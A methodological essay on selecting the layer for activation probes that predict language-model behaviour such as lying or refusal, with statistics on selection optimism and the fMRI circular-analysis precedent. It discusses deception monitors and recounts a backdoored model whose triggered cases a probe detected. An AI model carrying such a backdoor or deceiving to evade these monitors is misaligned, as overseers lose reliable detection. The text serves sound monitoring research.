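# Choosing the layer for a behaviour probe without using behaviour outcomes

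## What a behaviour probe is and why its layer must be chosen

A behaviour probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score meant to predict what the model will do, such as lie or refuse a request. Researchers want such scores because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation behind its answer. Probes also need little extra compute, because a model already produces the activations when it answers users (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025).

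A probe of this kind is applied to one layer of the network, and a modern model has dozens. An analyst who picks the layer where the scores best match recorded behaviour will make the probe look better than it is. There is more than one defensible way to avoid this, and the choice affects the published numbers.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the passage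 through layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vectors $h_\ell$ are the activations we are interested in. As the plus signs show, each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that this is why the running total is called the "residual stream". After layer 12, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to 12 have added.

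*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Saving the vector at the last token of the prompt, once before the first layer and once after each layer, gives 35 vectors per prompt, so there are 35 places to fit a probe.

Neighbouring layers share most of their content, so probes fitted to them tend to score similarly, but the residual stream changes more between distant layers. Anything the model computes at layer 15 is absent at layer 10, and later layers can make information that was easy to detect at a middle layer harder to detect. The analyst therefore fits a separate probe at every layer, which gives one candidate per layer from a single training set.

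### Two linear probes

Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights form a direction $w$, and the score of an input $x$ is $w^\top h_\ell(x)$, which measures how far its activation points in that direction.

The simplest direction is the difference of class means. Average the activations of the honest examples, average those of the dishonest ones, and subtract:

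$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced this method as mass-mean probing. It needs no tuning, but it does not account for noise, so a component whose average differs between the classes keeps its full weight even if it varies widely within each class.

Logistic regression instead learns the weights. It turns the score into a probability,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h_\ell(x) + b)}},$$

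and picks $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the prediction error on labelled examples plus a penalty on large weights:

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The penalty is there for a reason. Give a linear classifier 800 examples of 4,096 numbers each and, barring freak coincidences in the data, it can separate them perfectly under any labelling at all, random labels included. Accuracy on the training examples is thus useless for comparing layers, and any comparison needs examples that the fit did not use.

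### Scoring a probe against behaviour

When the behaviour is a yes-or-no matter, the usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen negative one. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative cases,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in +}\sum_{j \in -}\Big[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\Big].$$

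Suppose a model lies in 20 scenarios and tells the truth in 40. That makes 800 pairs of one lie and one truthful answer. If the probe scores the lie higher in 600 of them, its AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe usually scores the truthful answer higher.

When the behaviour comes in degrees, analysts correlate it with the score. With $s_i$ for the probe score and $b_i$ for the behaviour in scenario $i$,

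$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Neither measure requires a cut-off between "lying" and "honest", which is convenient here, because raw scores from different layers sit on different scales.

Once we have a measure, we can plot it against layer number and hope the plot shows which layer to choose. It did for the first probes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier at many depths of image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, the error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. Deeper layers gave better results because training pushes the last layer of such a network to make the same image classes that the probes predict linearly separable.

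A language model's last layer is used to predict the next token, and honesty need not be easiest to detect there. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted difference-of-means probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation on the training data, which was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. They used the same layers for their logistic-regression probes, which they acknowledge slightly favours the difference-of-means probes.

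Probe performance can also be nearly flat around its peak. Bajwa and Poesio's AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, probed several models for the personality trait that each of 60 questionnaire statements describes. Accuracy rose steeply over the first fifth of the depth and then stayed roughly level. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), AUROC differed by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward, for each model and concept.

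These curves all describe how well probes recover labels from text or questions of one kind, and the order of the layers can change on a different test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares layers 4 and 22 of Llama 3.3 70B for one lie-detection probe. On one evaluation, layer 22 scores 0.862 and layer 4 scores 0.645. On another, layer 4 scores 0.520 and layer 22 scores only 0.170, which means it ranks examples fairly strongly in the wrong direction. Reversing the probe's sign would turn 0.170 into 0.830, but an analyst who does this after seeing the outcomes has used them, just as if they had used them to pick the layer.

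### Concept labels and behaviour outcomes

People use "behaviour probe" for two rather different experiments, and advice that fits one can be meaningless for the other.

A concept-trained probe is trained on inputs with concept labels, such as statements labelled honest or dishonest, which someone assigned without observing the behaviour to be predicted. The analyst compares the probe's scores with behaviour outcomes, the measurements of what the model did, only after training. Wu and Shi (2026) used this approach in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. They wrote four versions of each of 70 everyday events, differing only in the sentence that gives the person's motive, and trained one logistic probe per motive on these texts. They then asked Gemma 4 12B to rate a whistleblower's motives and compared each rating with the probe's score at the token where the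 model was about to answer. For a whistleblower who reported internally, the two values for self-interest were close, at −0.11 and −0.15 on a common scale. For duty, the rating was much higher than the probe's score, at 1.18 against 0.69. Both results are informative because the probes were not trained on the whistleblower ratings. Wu and Shi had chosen the layers in a pilot run and preregistered them before generating the respondents for the confirmatory run.

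Barez and colleagues recount a more dramatic case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). The model had a backdoor, a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The detector was built from pairs of prompts in which the model was asked if it was doing something dangerous and answered yes in one and no in the other. It was the difference between the mean activations for the two answers. The training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the detector picked out triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which shifts the activations so much that many directions would have separated the cases.

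An outcome-trained probe is trained directly on records of what the model did. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation and then an answer. They trained a linear classifier to predict that answer from the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They also trained probes to predict refusals and failures to follow a required format. Their main experiments used layer 18 of 32. When they varied the layer, early layers did badly, and whether middle or late layers did best depended on the task and dataset.

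A probe trained on outcomes may learn which prompts tend to elicit the behaviour but little about the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a check for this. An outcome-trained probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.866 at its best layer. The same kind of probe still reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that had never produced the responses in question.

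"Blind" means different things in these two designs. With a concept-trained probe, the analyst can fit the probe and choose the layer before running any behavioural scenarios. An outcome-trained probe learns from behaviour outcomes, so the layer choice cannot be blind to behaviour, only to the outcomes held out for testing. *PRISM* (2026), which studies tool-calling models, trains its probes on one set of responses and chooses the layer on a separate validation set, without using the final-test outcomes.

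Some cases fall in between. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose the layer using a judge's labels on a base model's reasoning traces, then kept it fixed while the probe scored a different model. The choice used behaviour, but not the behaviour of the model being tested.

### Three jobs for data, and a worked example

Researchers can use data to fit the probe, choose its layer, and test the result. If they use the same outcomes to choose the layer and to test the result, the test can overstate how well the probe works.

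Suppose a model has 32 layers, as Llama-3.1-8B does, and activations of 4,096 numbers. An analyst has 400 concept pairs, each with an honest and a dishonest statement on the same subject, and 60 scenarios in which the model had some incentive to deceive. Each scenario has a behaviour score between 0 and 1, which is the share of repeated runs in which the model deceived. The analyst fits a difference-of-means probe at every layer on 320 of the pairs and holds out the other 80. The analyst keeps each pair together because splitting it would put statements on the same subject in both the training and held-out sets.

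| Job | Concept-trained probe (the example) | Outcome-trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the probe | 320 concept pairs | Outcomes from training scenarios |
| Choose the layer | 80 held-out pairs, or behaviour outcomes | Outcomes from validation scenarios |
| Test the result | Outcomes from the 60 scenarios | Outcomes from scenarios not yet used |

Now the analyst runs all 32 probes on the 60 scenarios and correlates each probe's scores with the behaviour. The figures below are invented and cover eight of the 32 layers.

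| Layer | Accuracy on held-out concept pairs | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Of the model's 32 layers, layer 14 gives the probe that best separates honest from dishonest statements, and its scores correlate with behaviour at 0.34. The probe at layer 19 is slightly worse on the statements, but its correlation with behaviour is 0.46, the highest of any layer. Reporting 0.46 as how well the probe predicts deception may overstate the result, because the layer was chosen for having the highest correlation. Layer 19 may really be where the model's representation of honesty affects its behaviour. A vector can hold information that later layers never use, so the best layer for the concept need not be the best for the behaviour.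 The higher correlation may also be due to chance, since a correlation from 60 scenarios has a standard error of a little over 0.1, about the size of the gap between the two layers. The part of the 0.46 that comes from choosing the highest correlation is called selection optimism. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) also uses this term for the gap between peak accuracy and the accuracy of a layer chosen on held-out data.

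One view is that the analyst should never have been able to choose between these numbers. Under this approach, called behaviour-blind selection, the analyst uses the 80 held-out pairs to choose layer 14 and reports 0.34 as the result, whatever the results at other layers.

Others would use behaviour outcomes to choose the layer, because the probe is meant to predict behaviour, as long as the probe is then scored on different scenarios. The analyst might choose the layer on 40 scenarios and test on the remaining 20, or rotate the split so that each of the 60 scenarios is used for testing once.

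The remaining view is that studies should publish the correlations for all 32 layers, plotted against depth, rather than a single number. Barez and colleagues lean towards this view, as their standards for probing studies include analysing trends across layers as well as the peak.

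## How choosing the layer on outcomes inflates the result

The analyst in the example has 32 correlations with behaviour, and layer 19 has the highest, at 0.46. Each of these numbers is partly luck, because 60 scenarios are only a sample of the situations in which the model might deceive. Write the measured correlation at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat r_\ell = \rho_\ell + \varepsilon_\ell,$$

where $\rho_\ell$ is the correlation that the same probe would have over an unlimited supply of similar scenarios and $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the sampling error. At a layer fixed in advance, the error averages out at about zero. Some samples make the probe look better than it is, others worse.

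At the winning layer the error does not average out. Call the layer with the highest measured correlation $k$ and the layer with the highest true correlation $m$. In every sample $\hat r_k$ is at least as large as $\hat r_m$, since otherwise $m$ would have won. Over many samples $\hat r_m$ averages $\rho_m$, and no layer has a true correlation above $\rho_m$. Therefore

$$E[\hat r_k] \;\ge\; \rho_m \;\ge\; E[\rho_k].$$

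The distance between the two ends is the selection optimism, and it equals $E[\varepsilon_k]$, the average error at the winning layer. A layer can win because its probe is good or because its error happens to raise its score, so the winning layer's error tends to be in its favour. New scenarios bring new errors, so this advantage does not carry over. The argument assumes only that each layer's own error averages zero. The errors can follow any distribution and be related in any way.

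### The size of the excess

To put a number on the excess, suppose first that all $L$ layers are equally good and that their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $s$. The winner is then simply the layer with the largest error, and

$$E[\max_\ell \hat r_\ell] - \rho = s\,\kappa_L,$$

where $\kappa_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two layers, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.07 for 32. The common shortcut $\sqrt{2\ln L}$ gives 2.63 for 32 layers, which is over a quarter too high.

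Independence is unrealistic here. The analyst scores every layer on the same scenarios, and neighbouring layers hold much the same content, so a sample that favours the probe at layer 18 will usually favour it at layer 19 too. Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation $c$. Each error then splits into a part that all layers share and a part of its own:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = s\left(\sqrt{c}\,u + \sqrt{1-c}\,v_\ell\right),$$

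with $u$ and all the $v_\ell$ independent standard normals. The shared part raises or lowers all the layers together, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts compete, and the excess becomes

$$s\,\sqrt{1-c}\;\kappa_L.$$

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses the same split for a different selection problem, in which a language model proposes several rewrites of its own instructions and keeps the one that scores best on a small set of questions.

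In the running example, suppose the probes are unrelated to deception at every layer. A correlation from 60 scenarios then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{59}$, or 0.13. The expected best correlation across the 32 layers is about 0.27 if the layers' errors are independent and about 0.09 if $c = 0.9$. The table adds two other measures, also for 32 equally good layers.

| Measure and sample | $s$ | Excess, $c=0$ | Excess, $c=0.5$ | Excess, $c=0.9$ |
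|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, 60 scenarios, true value 0 | 0.130 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.085 |
| AUROC, 20 lies and 40 truthful answers, true value 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.165 | 0.117 | 0.052 |
| Accuracy, 100 cases, true value 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.067 | 0.030 |

For accuracy, $s$ is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/100}$. If every probe has a true accuracy of 70%, the best layer would appear to reach almost 80% when the probes' errors are independent, and 73% when they are strongly correlated.

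The inflation depends heavily on $c$, which the analyst can estimate without looking at the behaviour. If probe scores and behaviour are unrelated, the errors at two layers correlate exactly as much as the two probes' scores do across the scenarios. In a real model the correlation will be high between neighbouring layers and lower between distant ones, so a single $c$ is a simplification, but it gives a rough sense of the scale. At $c=0.9$, choosing among 32 layers inflates the result about as much as choosing among two or three independent layers.

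The correlation $c$ between the layers' errors also affects how strong the evidence is that layer 19 is better than layer 14. With true correlations near 0.4, $s$ is about 0.11, and the difference between two layers' scores has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. If the errors are independent, this is 0.16, so a gap of 0.12 could easily be due to chance. At $c=0.9$ it is 0.05, and the same gap is more than two standard errors, though this overstates the evidence because layer 19 was chosen for having the highest score. A high $c$ therefore makes the best score less inflated and the ranking of the layers more reliable.

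### False positives

The search distorts significance tests as well. A test at the 5% level passes a worthless probe one time in twenty. If the analyst runs it on 32 worthless probes with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81.$$

With 60 scenarios, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 in either direction to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. Among 32 independent layers that have no real relationship to the behaviour, the highest correlation is expected to be 0.27, which is enough to pass. Correlated errors reduce this problem too, but at $c = 0.9$ the chance that at least one layer passes is still roughly one in six, more than three times the nominal 5%.

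A stricter threshold can make the significance test valid. The max-statistic permutation test, for example, sets the threshold by repeating the whole layer search on shuffled data. But a stricter threshold doesn't correct the estimate, so the 0.46 at layer 19 could be significantly above zero and still too high.

### Choices beyond the layer

The layer is seldom the only choice left open. Suppose the analyst also uses the outcomes to choose the probe's sign. If there is no true relation and the errors are independent, the expected best correlation rises only from 0.27 to 0.31. If $c = 0.9$, it rises from 0.09 to 0.18. With a fixed sign, the error shared across layers lowers the correlation as often as it raises it, so it adds nothing on average. With a free sign, it always raises the correlation. Even a single layer fixed in advance has an expected correlation of 0.10 when the sign is free.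 The similarity of the layers limits the inflation from choosing a layer, but gives little protection against the inflation from choosing a sign. A concept-trained probe doesn't need outcomes to choose its sign, because the honest and dishonest labels already fix it.

Choosing which tokens to use adds more candidates. A probe can score the last token of the prompt, the first token of the answer, the average activation over all tokens, or every token separately with only the highest score kept (the last two are forms of pooling). Trying all four at 32 layers makes 128 candidates. If their errors are independent, the expected best correlation from worthless probes rises only from 0.27 to 0.34, because $\kappa_L$ grows slowly, but at least one probe will almost certainly pass a 5% test. Adding token choices could matter more in practice than this increase suggests, since activations at different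 tokens may have less in common than activations at neighbouring layers, which would lower $c$.

Researchers who record electrical activity from the scalp make a similar choice when they pick a time window, the stretch after a stimulus over which they average the signal. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early study by Höfel and Jacobsen, who wrote that they chose their windows "after inspection of difference waves", and commends them for their openness. More often, researchers alternate between preliminary plots and preliminary tests for months and lose track of which came first. Someone who tries a few layers, changes the pooling and tries again will also struggle to count the candidates, and all the formulas above require that count.

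### When the excess vanishes

Two things make the excess go away: a layer that is clearly better than the rest, and enough data. Take just two layers, with a true gap $g$ between them, and let $\theta$ be the standard error of their measured difference. With normal errors the selection optimism is

$$\theta\,\varphi(g/\theta),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. It comes to $0.40\,\theta$ if the layers are equally good, $0.05\,\theta$ if the gap is two standard errors, and $0.004\,\theta$ if it is three. Once the better layer wins practically every time, luck has nothing left to decide.

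With many layers, what matters is how widely their true scores are spread. Hu and Tang treat the true values as normal draws with standard deviation $\tau$. Write $e = s\sqrt{1-c}$ for the individual part of the error. Their result is then that the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_L$$

on average. If $\tau = 0$, this is the earlier formula for equal layers. If the true spread is three times the error, the excess drops to under a third of that. The formula also shows how quickly more data helps. When the layers are equally good, four times as many scenarios halve the excess. When true differences dominate, four times as many scenarios cut it to about a quarter.

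Inflation is therefore a greater risk when the per-layer curve is flat, provided the errors are sizeable. Bajwa and Poesio's curve for deception is flat, but its AUROC is so close to 1 that there is little room for inflation.

Hu and Tang tested their normal model by picking the best rewrite in each round on a small number of questions and then measuring its advantage over the round's average on other questions. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the advantage seen on those questions remained on the others, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and between 8 and 256 selection questions, the model predicted this share with an average error of 0.064. Its predictions were somewhat too high where a few rewrites were disastrous, because the true effects were then far from normally distributed. In a preregistered study, they ran the loops for many rounds, always choosing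 the rewrite that scored best on the same set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

Extra data reduces the inflation only if it adds scenarios for each model, rather than more models. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, studied the same bias in Netflix's product tests, where the company launches whichever version did best. They show that the bias shrinks as the number of users in each test grows, but not as the number of tests grows. Similarly, suppose a probe study takes the best layer in each of ten models, using 60 scenarios per model, and averages the ten correlations. The average would be steadier than any single correlation but just as inflated.

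### Limits that do not assume normal errors

Everything so far with a number attached assumed normal errors, and real scores need not oblige. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, ask how bad the excess can get under any distribution at all. With $V$ for the sum of the error variances of $M$ candidates, they prove that the expected largest error is at most

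$$\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{2M}}\,\sqrt{V} \quad\text{for independent errors,}\qquad \frac{M-1}{M}\,\sqrt{V} \quad\text{for errors with no negative correlations.}$$

Both limits are sharp, meaning that some distribution reaches them, so nobody can improve them without further assumptions.

The limit is higher for correlated errors than for independent ones. This is consistent with the $\sqrt{1-c}$ above because the limit for correlated errors also covers errors that have zero correlation but still depend on one another. In the worst case, one randomly chosen candidate gets a large lucky error, and a common shock cancels the negative correlations that this would otherwise create. Knowing only that the errors are not negatively correlated therefore gives a weak guarantee.

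Knowing the size of the correlation is worth much more. The starting point of the proof is a general inequality that subtracts the variance of the average error:

$$E[\max_i Z_i] \le \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}}\,\sqrt{V - M\,E[\bar Z^2]}.$$

With equal variances $s^2$ and equal correlations $c$, the right-hand side becomes $s\sqrt{1-c}\,(M-1)/\sqrt{M}$. This contains the same factor $\sqrt{1-c}$ as before, but the derivation does not assume normality.

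These limits are poor predictions, though. For 32 layers and 60 scenarios with no true relation, the limit is 0.51 for independent errors and 0.71 for errors with no negative correlations, while normal errors give 0.27. At $c = 0.9$, the limit is 0.23, while normal errors give 0.09. The gap widens as the number of candidates grows, and Viakhirev and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about large pools from the worst case alone.

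Their experiments are more useful for judging what happens in practice. One compared eight ways of running a 7-billion-parameter language model, which differed in prompt and sampling settings. Choosing the top scorer on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, gave a score 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best candidate. The chosen candidate's true accuracy was 0.4 points below the best candidate's, so the selection optimism as defined here was about 3.5 points. All eight candidates had answered the same 64 questions. When each candidate instead got its own eight questions, the reported score was 18.9 points too high. The difference arose partly because each candidate answered fewer questions and partly because shared questions no longer correlated their scores. Layer selection normally tests every layer on the same examples, which reduces the inflation.

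With few test items, the normal formula usually predicts too much inflation, because an average of a few right-or-wrong answers cannot vary as far from its mean as a normal variable can. In the experiments, the median ratio of actual to predicted excess was 0.60 with 16 items in total and 0.96 with 1,024. The error was worst for candidates close to perfect accuracy. In three pools where all eight candidates scored above 95%, the normal model predicted an excess of nearly 8 points, but the actual excess was between 2.1 and 2.4. The figures in the table above should be reasonably accurate, as none of them is near the end of its scale, but the same calculation for a probe with an accuracy of 0.98 would overstate the inflation.

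### The precedent in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had the same argument about brain regions in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood oxygen in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Many studies correlated that signal with a personality or emotion score across people, and some reported correlations as high as 0.96. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) pointed out that neither measurement is reliable enough to produce correlations that high. If repeated personality tests correlate at about 0.8 and repeated scans at about 0.7, even a perfect underlying relation should produce a correlation of only about 0.74.

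Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had computed a correlation with behaviour at every voxel, kept the voxels where it was high, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from these studies. Vul and colleagues then ran the procedure on noise, with 10 simulated people and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices happened to correlate at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

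Choosing the best layer inflates the result much less than choosing the best voxel. With 10,000 independent voxels and 10 people, the highest correlation would typically be above 0.9 by chance alone, compared with 0.27 for 32 independent layers and 60 scenarios.

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, one of several replies in the same journal, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) objected that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step way to find regions reliably related to a trait. They accepted that correlations reported after such a search are biased upwards, but put the bias in Vul's own data at about 0.12, which they considered modest. Vul and colleagues had already argued against using the uninflated studies as a guide to the true values, because most of those studies had also been published for finding something significant. Critics quoted in The Psychologist also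 said that around 50 correlations were missing from the analysis, most of them unfavourable to its thesis. In the published version, Vul and colleagues acknowledged that clerical errors had caused omissions in an earlier graph and said they had corrected them.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, thought Vul et al.'s criticism was overstated and its main points were already familiar, including the need to correct for multiple tests. They complained that it cast suspicion on sound methods of inference. *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009) describes the problem as an ordinary selection bias that is not new or unique to fMRI.

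Much of the disagreement was over what the correlation was for. Lieberman and colleagues were right to defend a properly corrected search as enough to show that some region is related to the trait. Vul and colleagues cared about the size of the relation, because a correlation of 0.96 would be a milestone, while one of 0.1 could arise from something incidental, such as anxious people drinking more coffee. People who build behaviour probes generally want to know the size too, because a deception monitor is worth deploying only if it catches enough of the lies, and showing that some layer carries a signal doesn't establish that.

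In the same year, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined the wider problem in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They reviewed all 134 fMRI studies published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 (42%) selected data and then ran an analysis on it that was not independent of the selection. They did not conclude that the 57 studies were wrong, since the affected result was not always central and the distortion might have been small.

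One of their demonstrations is especially relevant to probes because it uses a classifier and a seemingly proper test set. People in a scanner viewed pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues first used all the data to choose voxels that responded differently between conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without the test runs, accuracy fell to chance on the random numbers and, in the real data, for the judgement task. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which was still significant. An analyst who picks layer 19 using all 60 scenarios and then divides them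 into training and test sets makes the same mistake. Cross-validation doesn't fix this unless the layer is chosen again in every fold.

Selection can inflate the result even when the selection rule differs from the final test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more strongly to A than to D, with a full correction for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels in which noise raised the response to A were more likely to be selected, which made the response to A look stronger than the response to B. Similarly, picking a layer by its AUROC for lying and then reporting its correlation with the rate of lying still gives a biased result if both measures come from the same scenarios.

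To avoid this inflation, Vul and colleagues proposed choosing the voxels "blind" to their correlation with behaviour, or choosing them on one half of the data and measuring the correlation on the other. Kriegeskorte and colleagues preferred to avoid selection where possible and report a whole-brain map corrected for the number of tests.

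## The case for choosing the layer blind to behaviour

Vul and colleagues' advice to choose voxels without looking at their correlation with behaviour carries over to probes almost unchanged. The analyst in the running example picks layer 14 because its probe best separates honest from dishonest statements, and only then looks at the 60 scenarios. The measured correlation at the chosen layer $k$ is still $\rho_k + \varepsilon_k$, but the error depends only on which scenarios ended up in the sample, and the scenarios had no part in choosing $k$. As long as the concept data are independent of the scenarios,

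$$E[\hat r_k \mid k] = \rho_k.$$

The error at the chosen layer averages zero, as it would at a layer picked at random. The search therefore adds no selection optimism, however many layers it covers, and nobody has to estimate $c$ or count candidates.

Fixing the layer in advance also makes a real effect easier to detect, because a single test needs no correction for searching across layers. With 60 scenarios, one correlation tested at the 5% level has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. If an analyst tests all 32 layers and divides the 5% equally among them (the Bonferroni correction), each correlation has to reach about 0.40. If the true correlation at layer 14 is 0.35, the single test would detect it about 79% of the time, and the corrected test at that layer about 33% of the time. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when layers resemble one another, and a max-statistic permutation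 test would set a threshold between 0.25 and 0.40, but any valid correction for the search makes real effects harder to detect.

Blind selection also uses data that is easier to produce. Writing 400 pairs of statements takes little effort, while each behaviour score requires many runs of the model in one scenario. The analyst uses the pairs to choose a layer and keeps all 60 scenarios for the test.

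The guarantee of an unbiased estimate covers only the chosen layer. If layer 19 really predicts deception better, 0.34 is still an unbiased estimate, but for a probe that was not the best available.

### The procedure on the running example

The analyst first splits the concept data, keeping related examples on the same side of the split. In the running example, this means keeping both members of a pair together. If many pairs concern the same topic or come from a handful of sentence templates, each topic or template should also stay on one side. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, built sentences that differ only in a demographic word, such as "man" or "woman", from 340 sentence contexts. They kept both members of a pair together and never let a context appear in both the training and test parts of a fold. Without that precaution, a probe can score well by recognising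 wording it was trained on. This would raise scores most at layers that carry a lot of surface wording, which could pull the choice towards the early layers.

Next the analyst fits the 32 probes on 320 pairs and scores them on the other 80. With fewer pairs, the analyst can cross-validate within the concept data instead. Layer 14 scores highest, at 0.99. That figure is itself somewhat optimistic because the analyst chose layer 14 for its high score, so reporting concept accuracy as a result requires a third set of pairs. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, split photographs labelled by emotion into three such sets, using 844 to fit the probes, 280 to choose the layers and another 280 to confirm the result once.

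The rule for ties has to be set before these scores are computed, because the choice of rule can change the layer. Taking the highest accuracy gives layer 14, while taking the earliest layer within 0.01 of the highest gives layer 12.

The analyst then records every other choice that could change the result. The layer number needs a counting convention because some software counts from zero. Layer 22 in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, is the model's 23rd layer. The analyst also records that a higher score means more deceptive, which the concept labels have already settled, and that the measure is the correlation between the score and the share of runs in which the model deceived. The token to read must be recorded too, because it can greatly affect the result. In Zhou's example, there are four emotions to choose from, so chance is 0.25. A probe reading the first token of the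 model's answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.661 at layer 0, because that token already encodes the answer. At the last token of the prompt, balanced accuracy at layer 0 was exactly 0.250.

Finally, the analyst runs the layer-14 probe once on the 60 scenarios. The correlation is 0.34, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.55 and a p-value of about 0.008. Neither the interval nor the p-value needs correcting for the layer search.

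Studies of neural networks trained on brain recordings similarly choose the layer before looking at test results. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) chooses the peak layer on validation data, and *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that making this choice on validation data instead of test data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average.

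### When many layers tie

Concept data are often so easy that the highest score hardly distinguishes one layer from another. Hai and Li's theory explains why. If the two classes form normal clouds of the same shape in activation space, the best AUROC that any probe can reach is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $s$ is the distance between the class means, measured in units of the spread within each class. (This $s$ is unrelated to the standard deviation in the previous section.) At $s = 4$ the formula gives 0.998. The 80 held-out pairs in the running example allow 6,400 comparisons of an honest with a dishonest statement, and at $s=4$ about 15 of them would come out in the wrong order. At $s=6$ the expected number is 0.07. A layer with a separation of 6 and a layer with a separation of 40 would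 therefore both score 1.000.

Hai and Li probed six models for four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). All 24 combinations scored 1.000 at a middle layer, although the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40. They also scanned every layer of the two smallest models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, and found that AUROC was close to 1 at every depth. They concluded that layer choice is nearly irrelevant in this setting.

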